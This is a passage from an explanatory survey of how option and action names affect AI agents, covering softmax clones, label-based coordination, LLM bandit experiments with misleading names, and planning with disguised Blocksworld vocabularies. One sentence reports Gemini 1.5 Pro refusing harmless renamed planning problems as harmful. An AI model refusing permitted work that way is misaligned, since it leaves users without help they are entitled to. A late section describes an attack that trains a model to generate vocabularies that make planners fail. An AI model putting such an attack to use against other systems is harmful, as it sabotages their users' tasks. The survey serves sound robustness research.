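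The arithmetic is correct, but an agent that drops equivariance and breaks ties by name also fails reflective stability, so equivariance is not the cause. Suppose an agent always takes the first option listed, and must choose between another agent that always presses B, listed first, and its own behaviour, listed second. Under one distribution only the first option lights the lamp, and under the other only the second does, which is how the agent saw the two buttons. By consequentialism, it therefore takes the first option and replaces itself. Similar constructions work for any other probability of pressing A.

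The contradiction doesn't require a set of distributions either. It also arises for a man who likes apples and oranges equally, knows which button gives which fruit, and tosses a coin to decide. If we replace "the lamp lights" with "he gets an apple", reflective stability first requires him to prefer a 50% chance of an apple to a 75% chance, and then, after the extra coin toss, to prefer the 75% chance. Yet he has done nothing irrational, because he doesn't care which fruit he gets. The principle is too strong because it requires an agent to stick to its own behaviour even when it considers the alternative just as good.

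A weaker principle would require only that an agent never strictly prefer to be replaced. The man satisfies it, and so does an agent that finds the two prospects for the lamp equally good or incomparable. But the conflict remains for an agent that wants the lamp to light and judges each prospect by its lower probability. Before the coin toss, such an agent would rather hand over control, which guarantees a 50% chance that the lamp lights, than keep control, which could leave the chance as low as 25%.

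Economists have long known of a closely related problem with ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* that theories of ambiguity aversion generally have to give up either dynamic consistency, which means sticking to one's best plan, or consequentialism. Unlike Afonso, they define consequentialism as ignoring what would have happened in cases that can no longer occur.

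Their experiment distinguishes the two. Its 157 subjects bet on the colour of a card from a bag of 200, of which 66 were red and the rest blue and yellow in unknown proportions. Odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. Subjects first named one colour for an odd card and one for an even card. Anyone who named blue for odd and yellow for even had a known chance of winning, 67 in 200, because any shortage of blue meant more yellow. The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even, which removed this hedge, and let the subjects bet again. After learning that the card is odd, an ambiguity-averse person who sticks to the plan stays with blue, while one who considers only the remaining possibilities switches to red, which has a known chance of winning of 33 in 100.

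About a third of the subjects were ambiguity-averse, and most of these kept to consequentialism and abandoned their plans. Theorists disagree about what people ought to do. Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep dynamic consistency by letting the agent update only some of the distributions in its set, with the selection depending on the choice it faced. In Afonso's example, an agent that wants a guaranteed 50% could then press B after heads, as it would have planned to do. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that consequentialism and dynamic consistency are compatible if we consider only the contingencies that the decision maker actually envisages.

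Afonso offers several ways out. One is to define reflective stability using some kind of equivalence classes, which could remove the problem with the apple and the orange. Another is to base a replacement for utility on the structure of minds instead of on principles of rational action. He also suggests that it may make no sense to assign no probability at all to a yes-or-no question, and he allows that every possible way of behaving might be wrong.

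A commenter on the post asked how the consequences of A and B could be swapped if A is sparing the infant Hitler and B is killing him. Afonso answered that A is whatever comes first in the list, and that swapping the consequences is like swapping the cables behind two buttons. The commenter accepted this. "Killing Hitler" is not an arbitrary label, because it tells us a great deal about what is likely to follow. Under consequentialism, however, that information must already be in the probability distributions, and the swap is harmless only if it is.

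### Copies of an option

Many policies assign probabilities by softmax, which gives each option a positive weight that grows with its score, then divides that weight by the sum of all the weights. Ragain and Ugander call this formula the multinomial logit model. It follows from the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available.

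Softmax is equivariant if the scores don't depend on labels, but it is sensitive to copies. Two options with equal scores each get a probability of 1/2. If we add a copy of one of them, all three get 1/3, so the copied option's combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, listing an option k times multiplies its odds by k. A tool that the agent would call 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4, and listing it three times raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Shuffling the names doesn't correct this, because the number of copies stays the same.

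The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener chooses a recording of Debussy's quartet over one of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony with probability 3/5. If the shop also stocks the Eighth under another conductor, and the listener likes both versions equally, Luce's axiom gives the three recordings weights of 3, 2 and 2. The probability of choosing Debussy then falls to 3/7, so the listener would now choose Beethoven more often than Debussy.

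In the better-known version, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's axiom, the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Presumably it should stay at 1/2, with 1/4 for each bus. But then the ratio of driving to taking the blue bus would change from 1:1 to 2:1, and under the axiom, adding an option must leave that ratio unchanged. So no rule can satisfy both the axiom and this intuition.

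Copying an option under new names can make an agent choose it more often. If the options are equally good, the agent loses no reward, though the change may matter to the companies that run them. If the copied option is worse, the agent loses reward. Suppose a softmax policy calls a good tool 80% of the time and a poor one 20%. With four copies of the poor tool, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 4 to 4, so the agent calls a poor tool half the time. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option would still call the good tool.

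A policy can avoid the problem by first choosing between kinds of option and then between copies of the same kind. Van der Pol and colleagues do this in effect by dividing a merged action's probability equally among the actions it combines, which works well for exact copies. But a red bus that takes a slightly different route from the blue one is only partly a copy, and someone has to decide whether it counts as a new kind, just as someone has to decide whether light and heavy rain are one state or two.

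Voting theory has a similar requirement. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as a group of candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never affects whether the winner comes from that group, or which candidate outside the group wins.

Some common rules fail this test, and in different directions. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. If A gains a clone and A's supporters divide equally between the two, A and its clone each get 30 first-choice votes and B wins with 40. An agent that queries a model many times and takes the most frequent answer can fail in the same way, because the best tool may split its votes with a copy.

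Under the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, a clone can instead help the candidate it copies. Suppose 40 voters now prefer A and 60 prefer B, and everyone ranks the clone just below A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140 points and B gets 60 × 2 = 120, so A wins only because of the clone. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes, gives the same result with and without the clone in both examples.

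### When agents need the labels

So far, the label has not affected an option's value. This changes when two agents are rewarded for making the same choice, because an option's value to each agent then depends on what the other chooses, and labels may guide that choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they and their partner gave the same answer. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. Two people drawn at random from such a group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if both ignored the names. An answer that stands out in this way is called a focal point.

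With K equally good options, two agents that ignore labels and choose independently pick the same option with probability 1/K. If they see the same names and share a convention such as "take the first in alphabetical order", they always pick the same option. An equivariant policy cannot follow this convention.

In 1990, Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied how players without common labels can coordinate through repeated play. Once two players have matched, they can both repeat their choices, because their history has made that option special. With two options, each player can choose at random until they match, which takes one failed round on average. If the players see each other's choices, adding a third option lets them match sooner on average. They fail in the first round with probability 2/3, but a failure leaves exactly one option that neither has tried, and both can choose it next.

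Hengyuan Hu and colleagues brought the problem to machine learning in a 2020 paper on "other-play", a way of training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. In their lever game, two players each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained with copies of themselves settle on one of the nine better levers. Separately trained agents may settle on different ones, so they match only one time in nine and their average reward is about 0.11.

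Other-play trains each agent with a partner whose labels have been randomly permuted in a way that preserves the payoffs. This is related to symmetrisation, but the relabelling applies to one partner relative to the other. Suppose two agents are paid only if they pull the same lever, and nine levers pay 1 while a tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained with other-play can't coordinate on a lever's name, so they learn to pull the only lever with a different payoff and earn 0.9. They would earn 1 if they could agree on a name. If all ten levers paid 1, other-play would earn only 0.1 on average, while agents that agreed on a name would still earn 1.

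Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in other-play in 2021. They formalised "label-free coordination", in which separately trained agents share a learning algorithm but not the labels of actions and observations. Other-play can have several best solutions that are incompatible with one another. Suppose two players have just chosen the same lever out of two and are about to play again. They can guarantee another match without relying on labels if both stay or if both switch, but an agent that stays will fail with a partner that switches. Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal for their problem. They then concluded that the problem didn't match what researchers wanted from cooperation between strangers, because an arbitrary tie-break agreed in advance is a convention that strangers lack.

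A convention based on names also fails if the agents see different names. Two applications connected to the same MCP servers may add different prefixes to the tool names, so the rule "take the first in alphabetical order" can send their agents to different servers.

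## Do language models explore by reward or by label?

An agent that acts alone and sees its rewards doesn't need names to find the best option, because it can try them all. Whether a language model tries every option depends on the model and the names. In the most direct experiment, two open models kept choosing a misleadingly named option for most of a ten-turn task, because they usually stopped trying others once they got a positive reward. A small model from Google's Gemini family usually tried every option and lost much less reward.

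### What a bandit algorithm uses

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. The name comes from old slot machines, or "one-armed bandits" (*Bandits roaming Hilbert space*, 2025). The agent can exploit, by pulling the arm that has given the best rewards so far, or explore, by pulling another to learn more about it. It may never find the best arm if it explores too little, but too much exploration wastes pulls on arms already shown to be poor.

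The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) writes the score as

average reward + C × √(log N / n),

where N is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and C controls how much the rule explores. The second term is a bonus for arms with few pulls. In an example from the paper, with C = 1 and 21 pulls in all, arm 1 has averaged 1.723 over ten pulls and arm 4 has averaged 0.995 over two. Their scores are 2.27 and 2.23, so the rule pulls arm 1. If two more pulls of arm 1 left its average unchanged, the scores would be 2.23 and 2.25, and the rule would switch to arm 4.

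The formula contains only counts and averages, so names can affect UCB only when it has to break a tie.

For the same reason, UCB cannot benefit from an accurate name. An agent can do better by treating a name as evidence and giving it up when the results are bad. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a text game in which a locked chest blocks the exit and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing, but the rule may have changed. Suppose it has changed with probability ν, in which case only the hammer works, and it always does. An unchanged key fails by bad luck with probability 0.2, so after k failures the probability of a change is

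π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ).

The hammer now succeeds with probability π(k) and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π(k)), so the hammer is more likely to succeed once π(k) exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. If ν is 5%, π(k) is 0.21 after one failure and 0.57 after two, so an ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

### Early experiments

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems, with the arms presented as buttons to press or advertisements to show. In the main problem, one of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others did so with probability 0.4. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a handful of times and then never again. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well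 was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, summarized each arm's results and let it reason step by step.

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort requests into categories and told them only whether each answer was right. A category name such as "calendar update" is a strong hint about which requests belong to it. When the researchers replaced the names of 150 categories with numbered labels, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.8%, about chance, to 27.6%. The model did not improve without rewards, so the learning depended on them.

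Models generally learned more slowly with numbered labels than with real names, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because the real names were evidence about the right answer. Researchers have to use names that point to the wrong option to find out whether a model relies on names too much.

### Names that point to the wrong arm

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, did this with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25 points over ten turns. In the main condition, each arm paid the same amount every time, so a single pull was enough to learn its value. The researchers used four kinds of name, with these examples:

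| Kind of name | Arm paying 75 | Arm paying 50 | Arm paying 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | f4tjo5 | 88pdak | 4y11s9 |
| Sentiment words | Phenomenal | Typical | Repulsive |
| Ranks | Highest Reward | Intermediate Reward | Lowest Reward |
| World knowledge | Productive Grassland | Rocky Hills | Arid Desert |

The table shows the helpful names. The misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst arms. The prompt presented the task as an abstract bandit with no world-knowledge names, as a farmer's choice between fields, or as a website's choice of clothes to recommend to a user in a given climate. At every turn, the prompt listed each arm's name, how many times the model had chosen it and its average reward. The researchers shuffled the order of the arms before each run, so any preference for a position should average out.

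They ran each condition ten times on the open models OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B and on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They report regret as a share of the 500 points an agent would lose by always pulling the worst arm. UCB tries each arm once and then stays with the best, so it loses 25 + 50 = 75 points, for a regret of 0.15. An agent that picks an arm at random and never leaves it has an expected regret of 0.5. The table gives the results for ranks and random strings.

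| Model | Names | Bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Helpful ranks | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| | Misleading ranks | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| | Random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Helpful ranks | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | Misleading ranks | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| | Random strings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Helpful ranks | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
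| | Misleading ranks | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| | Random strings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB | Any | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With helpful ranks, Qwen and OLMo beat UCB because they chose the best arm immediately. With misleading ranks, they did far worse than random choice. In the clothing scenario, OLMo recommended the worst item at every turn in all ten runs. A developer who tested only helpful names would conclude that both models were better than UCB at this task.

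The results for random strings show that the two models fail for different reasons. OLMo's regret of 0.47 in the farm and clothing scenarios is close to the 0.5 expected from picking an arm at random and staying there. OLMo hardly explores whatever the arms are called, and a meaningful name mainly determines which arm it gets stuck on. In the farm scenario, its average regret over helpful and misleading ranks is also (0.03 + 0.91)/2 = 0.47. But Qwen tried all three arms in every run with random strings and did about as well as UCB. With helpful ranks in the abstract scenario, it never tried a second arm, so the ranks suppressed its exploration.

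Sentiment words had a weaker effect. Misleading ones raised Qwen's regret to between 0.29 and 0.34 and left Gemini's at 0.15. The effect of world knowledge varied with the scenario. Misleading field names didn't affect Gemini, but its regret was 0.56 with misleading clothing names and 0.07 with helpful ones.

Austin and colleagues print Gemini's reasoning from one clothing run set in a cold climate. The model had earned 50 from a midweight T-shirt and 25 from a flannel shirt. It dismissed the untried tank top, which would have paid 75, as the worst choice for cold weather. Later it went back to the flannel shirt, which had paid 25 both times, because flannel suited the climate better. Dismissing the tank top was a sensible first guess, since the label describes the item and few people want a tank top in the cold. Returning to the flannel shirt is harder to defend, although the prompt said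 that rewards were random draws and the model had seen only two of them.

### Why the models don't leave

A misleading name leads the model to a poor arm, which gives a positive reward. The model has nothing to compare this reward with, so 25 points may look like a success. It chooses the same arm again and leaves the better arms untried. With misleading ranks, OLMo tried an average of 1.5 of the three arms in the abstract scenario, 1.1 in the farm scenario and 1.0 in the clothing scenario.

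Staying can be reasonable if names are reliable enough. Suppose the names are helpful with probability q and misleading otherwise. An agent that stays with the favoured arm for all ten turns loses 500 × (1 − q) points on average, and an agent that tries every arm once and keeps the best loses 75. Staying is therefore better only if q is above 0.85. Over 100 turns, the maximum loss from staying is 5,000 points, and q would have to be above 0.985. As in the two-button calculation, a longer task increases the loss from never checking but not the loss from checking.

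Austin and colleagues also tested arms that gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75, each 100 points lower than before. The gaps between the arms are the same, so UCB behaves as before, but the language models explored much more. With misleading ranks, Qwen's regret fell to between 0.15 and 0.20, and OLMo's fell to between 0.28 and 0.42. Misleading clothing names still had an effect, with regrets of 0.46 for Qwen, 0.38 for OLMo and 0.27 for Gemini.

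To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers forced the model to choose the favoured arm first. They set that arm's reward to a value between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.1, and recorded whether the model switched on the next turn. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero. Gemini showed this pattern only with the clothing names. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

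Austin and colleagues suggest that models interpret a reward on a scale learned from ordinary text, where a negative number usually means something has gone wrong. This is a fair guess when the prompt doesn't give the scale. But it means a developer can change how much a model explores, and so how far it relies on names, by adding the same constant to every reward.

### Warning the model

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One warned the model that names might be misleading and need not correlate with reward. The other combined this warning with the instruction "Make sure to explore". The table shows the regret for ranks, averaged over the three scenarios.

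| Model | Ranks | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Helpful | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| | Misleading | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Helpful | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| | Misleading | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Helpful | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| | Misleading | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

With the warning alone, Qwen and OLMo had more regret than a random choice when the ranks were misleading. Adding the instruction brought every average regret to between 0.17 and 0.23, not far above UCB, but Qwen and OLMo lost nearly all the benefit of helpful names. Gemini already explored enough, and it did slightly worse with the instruction than with the warning alone because it kept trying arms that had already proved poor.

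The instruction was never tested without the warning, so we can't tell how much the warning contributed to their combined effect. The warning was also unreliable. With misleading field names, Qwen's regret rose from 0.28 to 0.45 after the warning, though this could be chance with only ten runs.

A prompt is easier to change than a model, which a developer might instead train on renamed tools. But telling a model to explore doesn't tell it when to stop. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, leave that decision to a classical algorithm and use the language model only to predict each arm's reward. In one version, the arm with the best prediction gets most of the probability, and every other arm i gets

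pᵢ = 1 / (μ + γ × gapᵢ),

where gapᵢ is how far its predicted reward falls short of the best, and μ and γ are constants. Suppose μ = 3 and γ = 10, and a misleading name makes the model predict 0.5 too little for the best arm, which puts it 0.5 behind the leader. The algorithm still pulls that arm with probability 1/8 at each turn, so it will probably find the mistake within about ten turns.

Sun and colleagues tested another version on two text datasets. It picks the arm with the highest prediction and makes the predictions more random early on. Letting the model choose directly worked about as well when it could use the meaning of the arms, but much worse when the arms had no useful meaning. They didn't test misleading names, so the benefit in that case is an inference from the formula.

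### Do stronger models have the same problem?

The largest effects in the semantic bandit are too big to be due to chance, even with only ten runs, and they persisted when Austin and colleagues added noise to the rewards. Small differences, such as 0.13 against 0.15, mean little. Gemini did better, but the reason is unclear because the researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning (roughly a hundred words) and set no limit for Gemini. Its advantage may come from the longer reasoning, the model or both.

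Model size alone doesn't explain how well a model resists misleading ranks. With misleading ranks in the abstract scenario, the regret of Qwen3 models was 0.95 with 8 billion parameters, 0.49 with 14 billion and 0.79 with 32 billion. Gemini's resistance also weakened when there were more arms. With five arms, its regret under misleading ranks in that scenario rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three arms on average. Exploring five arms in ten turns necessarily incurs more regret, but with helpful ranks Gemini's regret was only 0.09.

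Studies of stronger models have mostly used letters as names, so they measure arbitrary preferences rather than trust in a meaningful name. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek to search for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, with 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. Both planets yielded gold with probability 0.25. The label affected where the models started much more than where they settled. They almost always visited X first. At the least random setting, they then made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet in 90% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, but that planet was often Y. In the reported averages, X's share of visits ranges from 44% to 61%.

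An agent loses no reward by settling on one of two equally good planets. In a second condition, Wang and colleagues made X the better planet, and the models did well, but Y was never the better planet. The researchers also always listed X first and allowed only a one-token answer. Their results therefore can't show whether the models preferred the letter or the position, whether the preference would have reduced their reward, or whether reasoning would have removed it.

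*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the effect of extended reasoning. Of four buttons, A to D, one was biased and lit up red 90% of the time, while the others did so 50% of the time. The agent tested buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased one. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose which buttons to test almost independently of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it named had a 52% probability of being the biased one, given the evidence. Extended reasoning raised this probability to 80%.

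Extended reasoning helped models interpret evidence much more than it helped them gather it. Averaged over eight models, it cut the loss from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor tests by 3.0. With or without extended reasoning, every model chose worse tests than the human participants. Guiomar and colleagues estimated how strongly each model favoured particular buttons regardless of the evidence. Extended reasoning only partly reduced these preferences, which varied widely even among the best models.

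Shuffling the options doesn't always remove such preferences either. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that a model playing a card game strongly favoured certain decks in the first round, and that shuffling the decks weakened the effect of their order but didn't eliminate it.

Even neutral names can differ in how easy they are to use. *Lomekwi* (2026) compared single letters, nonsense words and random strings in a task where Claude Opus had to discover what various objects did, with fresh labels in every episode. The model did best with single letters, solving 26 out of 40 episodes and never inventing an object or losing track of one. A low score with random strings can therefore reflect difficulty with the strings themselves. Qwen and Gemini evidently had no such difficulty in the semantic bandit, where they did about as well as UCB when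 the options had random strings as names, but a longer task gives a model many more names to track.

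## Can language models plan when the actions are renamed?

An agent in a bandit task has to try an option to find out what it does, but a planning prompt describes the effects of every action, so an agent could ignore the names. Early language models still failed almost completely when researchers renamed the actions. Some newer models solve nearly as many problems with random strings as with ordinary names, though they reason for longer. Names designed to confuse a model still cause many failures.

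### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build particular stacks. A state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment, such as "the orange block is on the table". Each action a has preconditions, prec(a), which are the facts that must hold before the hand can perform it. It also has a set of facts that it makes true, add(a), and a set that it makes false, del(a). If s contains all of prec(a), performing a leads to the state

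s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Suppose the blue block is on the orange one and the goal is the reverse. A valid plan is to unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick up orange and stack it on blue. For each action in a plan, a checking program such as VAL checks that the preconditions hold and updates the state. It then checks that the final state meets the goal. It would reject a plan that began by picking up the orange block, because a block can be picked up only if nothing is on top of it.

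Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem in different words. The table shows the rule for picking up a block.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up a | attack a |
| Preconditions | a is clear, a is on the table, the hand is empty | province a, planet a, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding a | pain a |
| Becomes false | a is clear, a is on the table, the hand is empty | province a, planet a, harmony |

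*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) prints a version that calls putting down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". The plan above becomes "feast blue from orange, succumb blue, attack orange, overcome orange from blue".

A classical planner searches for a plan by repeatedly applying the formula for s′. It uses names only to tell whether two facts are the same, and a one-to-one renaming never changes whether they are. A plan therefore works exactly when its renamed version works. As with UCB, names can affect only how the planner breaks ties.

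### What early models scored

Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the planners did not depend on knowledge of particular domains. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models. It covers Blocksworld and a delivery problem, and includes versions disguised with misleading words or random strings.

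*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Without a worked example in the prompt, the model solved 210 with the ordinary names, one with the Mystery names and none with random strings. An example with step-by-step reasoning raised the Mystery score to 54 and left the ordinary score almost unchanged, at 214. The researchers concluded that the model's successes were "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning", since a change of names should not affect reasoning.

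This inference is open to question because people would presumably also find it harder to plan with "harmony" and "province", and we wouldn't conclude that they cannot reason. The same study tested people only with the ordinary names, and 39 of 50 produced a valid plan for a Blocksworld problem. Still, a fall from 210 to one is hard to explain by the inconvenience of unfamiliar names alone.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ordinary language models available by September 2024. The best solved 62.6% of the 600 problems under ordinary names, but none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems, saying that doing so would be harmful, perhaps because the prompt asked it to plan a series of attacks.

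OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the problems under ordinary names, 52.8% under the Mystery names and 37.3% under random strings. Its average time per problem was 40, 83 and 111 seconds respectively. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in all three versions in about a quarter of a second each.

Letting a model check its own work helped less when the names were disguised. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise and revise its plans up to ten times. Its score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld, but only from 22.3% to 37.8% on the paper's version of Mystery Blocksworld. Replacing the model's criticism with a perfect checker gave 37.3%, so the difficulty on the disguised problems was producing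 a correct plan, not noticing a wrong one.

### Newer models on harder problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld, elevator scheduling, deliveries and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised version, random strings replace the names of all actions, objects and predicates (the properties and relations that facts describe). Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans.

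| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won one of the competition's tracks, on problems with ordinary names. It nearly matched the planner when random strings replaced those names, so the old conclusion that language models can plan only with familiar words no longer holds.

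Models that solve more tasks generally lose a smaller share of them when the actions are renamed, though not always. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer tasks than GPT-5 under either set of names, but its proportional loss was less than half as large. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to zero partly because the tasks are hard. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 18% on puzzles with only four blocks.

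Some models now come close to solving the original benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% over four PlanBench datasets, two of them disguised. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but it solved every problem in three of the four datasets when it worked through a pipeline based on PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems.

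### Renaming a few symbols at a time

A disguised benchmark often contains different problems from the ordinary one, so a lower score could mean that the problems are harder. To avoid this, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld problems while replacing a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. The states, rules and shortest plans stayed the same. Qwen 2.5-72B is an open model, older than most in the table above.

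| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

With so few problems, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the fall from 27 to 16 is probably real. The model never declined to answer. Its extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions were not met.

Debnath and colleagues also tested a classical estimate of difficulty that ignores names and counts how many steps it takes to reach each goal if actions never make anything false. Its rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.89 on Blocksworld and 0.92 on Mystery Blocksworld. A problem's structure thus predicts the length of its solution whatever names are used, but not how likely a language model is to find it.

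It is unclear how far these results apply to other models. On separately generated sets of 40 problems, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the disguised ones, while the smaller Qwen 2.5-14B solved 40% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for the larger model's result. The two sets contain different problems, a flaw that their main experiment avoids.

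### Meaningless and deceptive names

Actions can be renamed with misleading words, such as "attack" in the Mystery set, or with random strings, which suggest nothing about what the action does. Neither has been consistently harder for models. o1-preview did worse with random strings than with the Mystery words, but the random-string prompts also used a different format, and the Mystery words had been public for some time and could have appeared in the model's training data.

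In more recent experiments, models mostly do worse when the new names are real words than when they are random strings. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could work out the state of a game several moves ahead from its written rules. Disguising the names in the rules of 35 games lowered performance only mildly, with dictionary words lowering it the most and random strings the least.

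Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on the same Blocksworld puzzles with 15 different sets of replacement words. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words fit together into another coherent subject, such as gardening or a court case, or suggested reversible pairs like "open" and "close". Unrelated words lowered accuracy less. A developer who tested only one set of words could have got almost any result in this range.

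*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, by Obadinma and Zhu (2026), goes further by searching for names that make plans fail. A small language model proposes a new vocabulary for a target model to plan with. The small model receives a reward when the plan fails, and a further reward for choosing words far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver confirms that each renamed problem can still be solved. The table shows the success rates of two reasoning models that wrote their plans in one go. In "Go to object" and "Unlock", an agent moves around a grid.

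| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names from the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

These are close to worst-case results, since the attacker learned from the failures of a related DeepSeek model. They are weak evidence about names that a programmer would choose innocently, but the attack carried over to o4-mini, which had no part in the training. Asking the small model for deceptive names wasn't enough without training. When Obadinma and Zhu tried this, o4-mini solved 72% of the Blocksworld problems, far more than it solved with random words.

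Seeing the result of each action before choosing the next helped in the grid tasks. With the attacker's names, DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 29% to 92% for going to an object and from 14% to 53% for unlocking a door. In Blocksworld, however, this lowered scores even with the ordinary names.

### What the remaining gap measures

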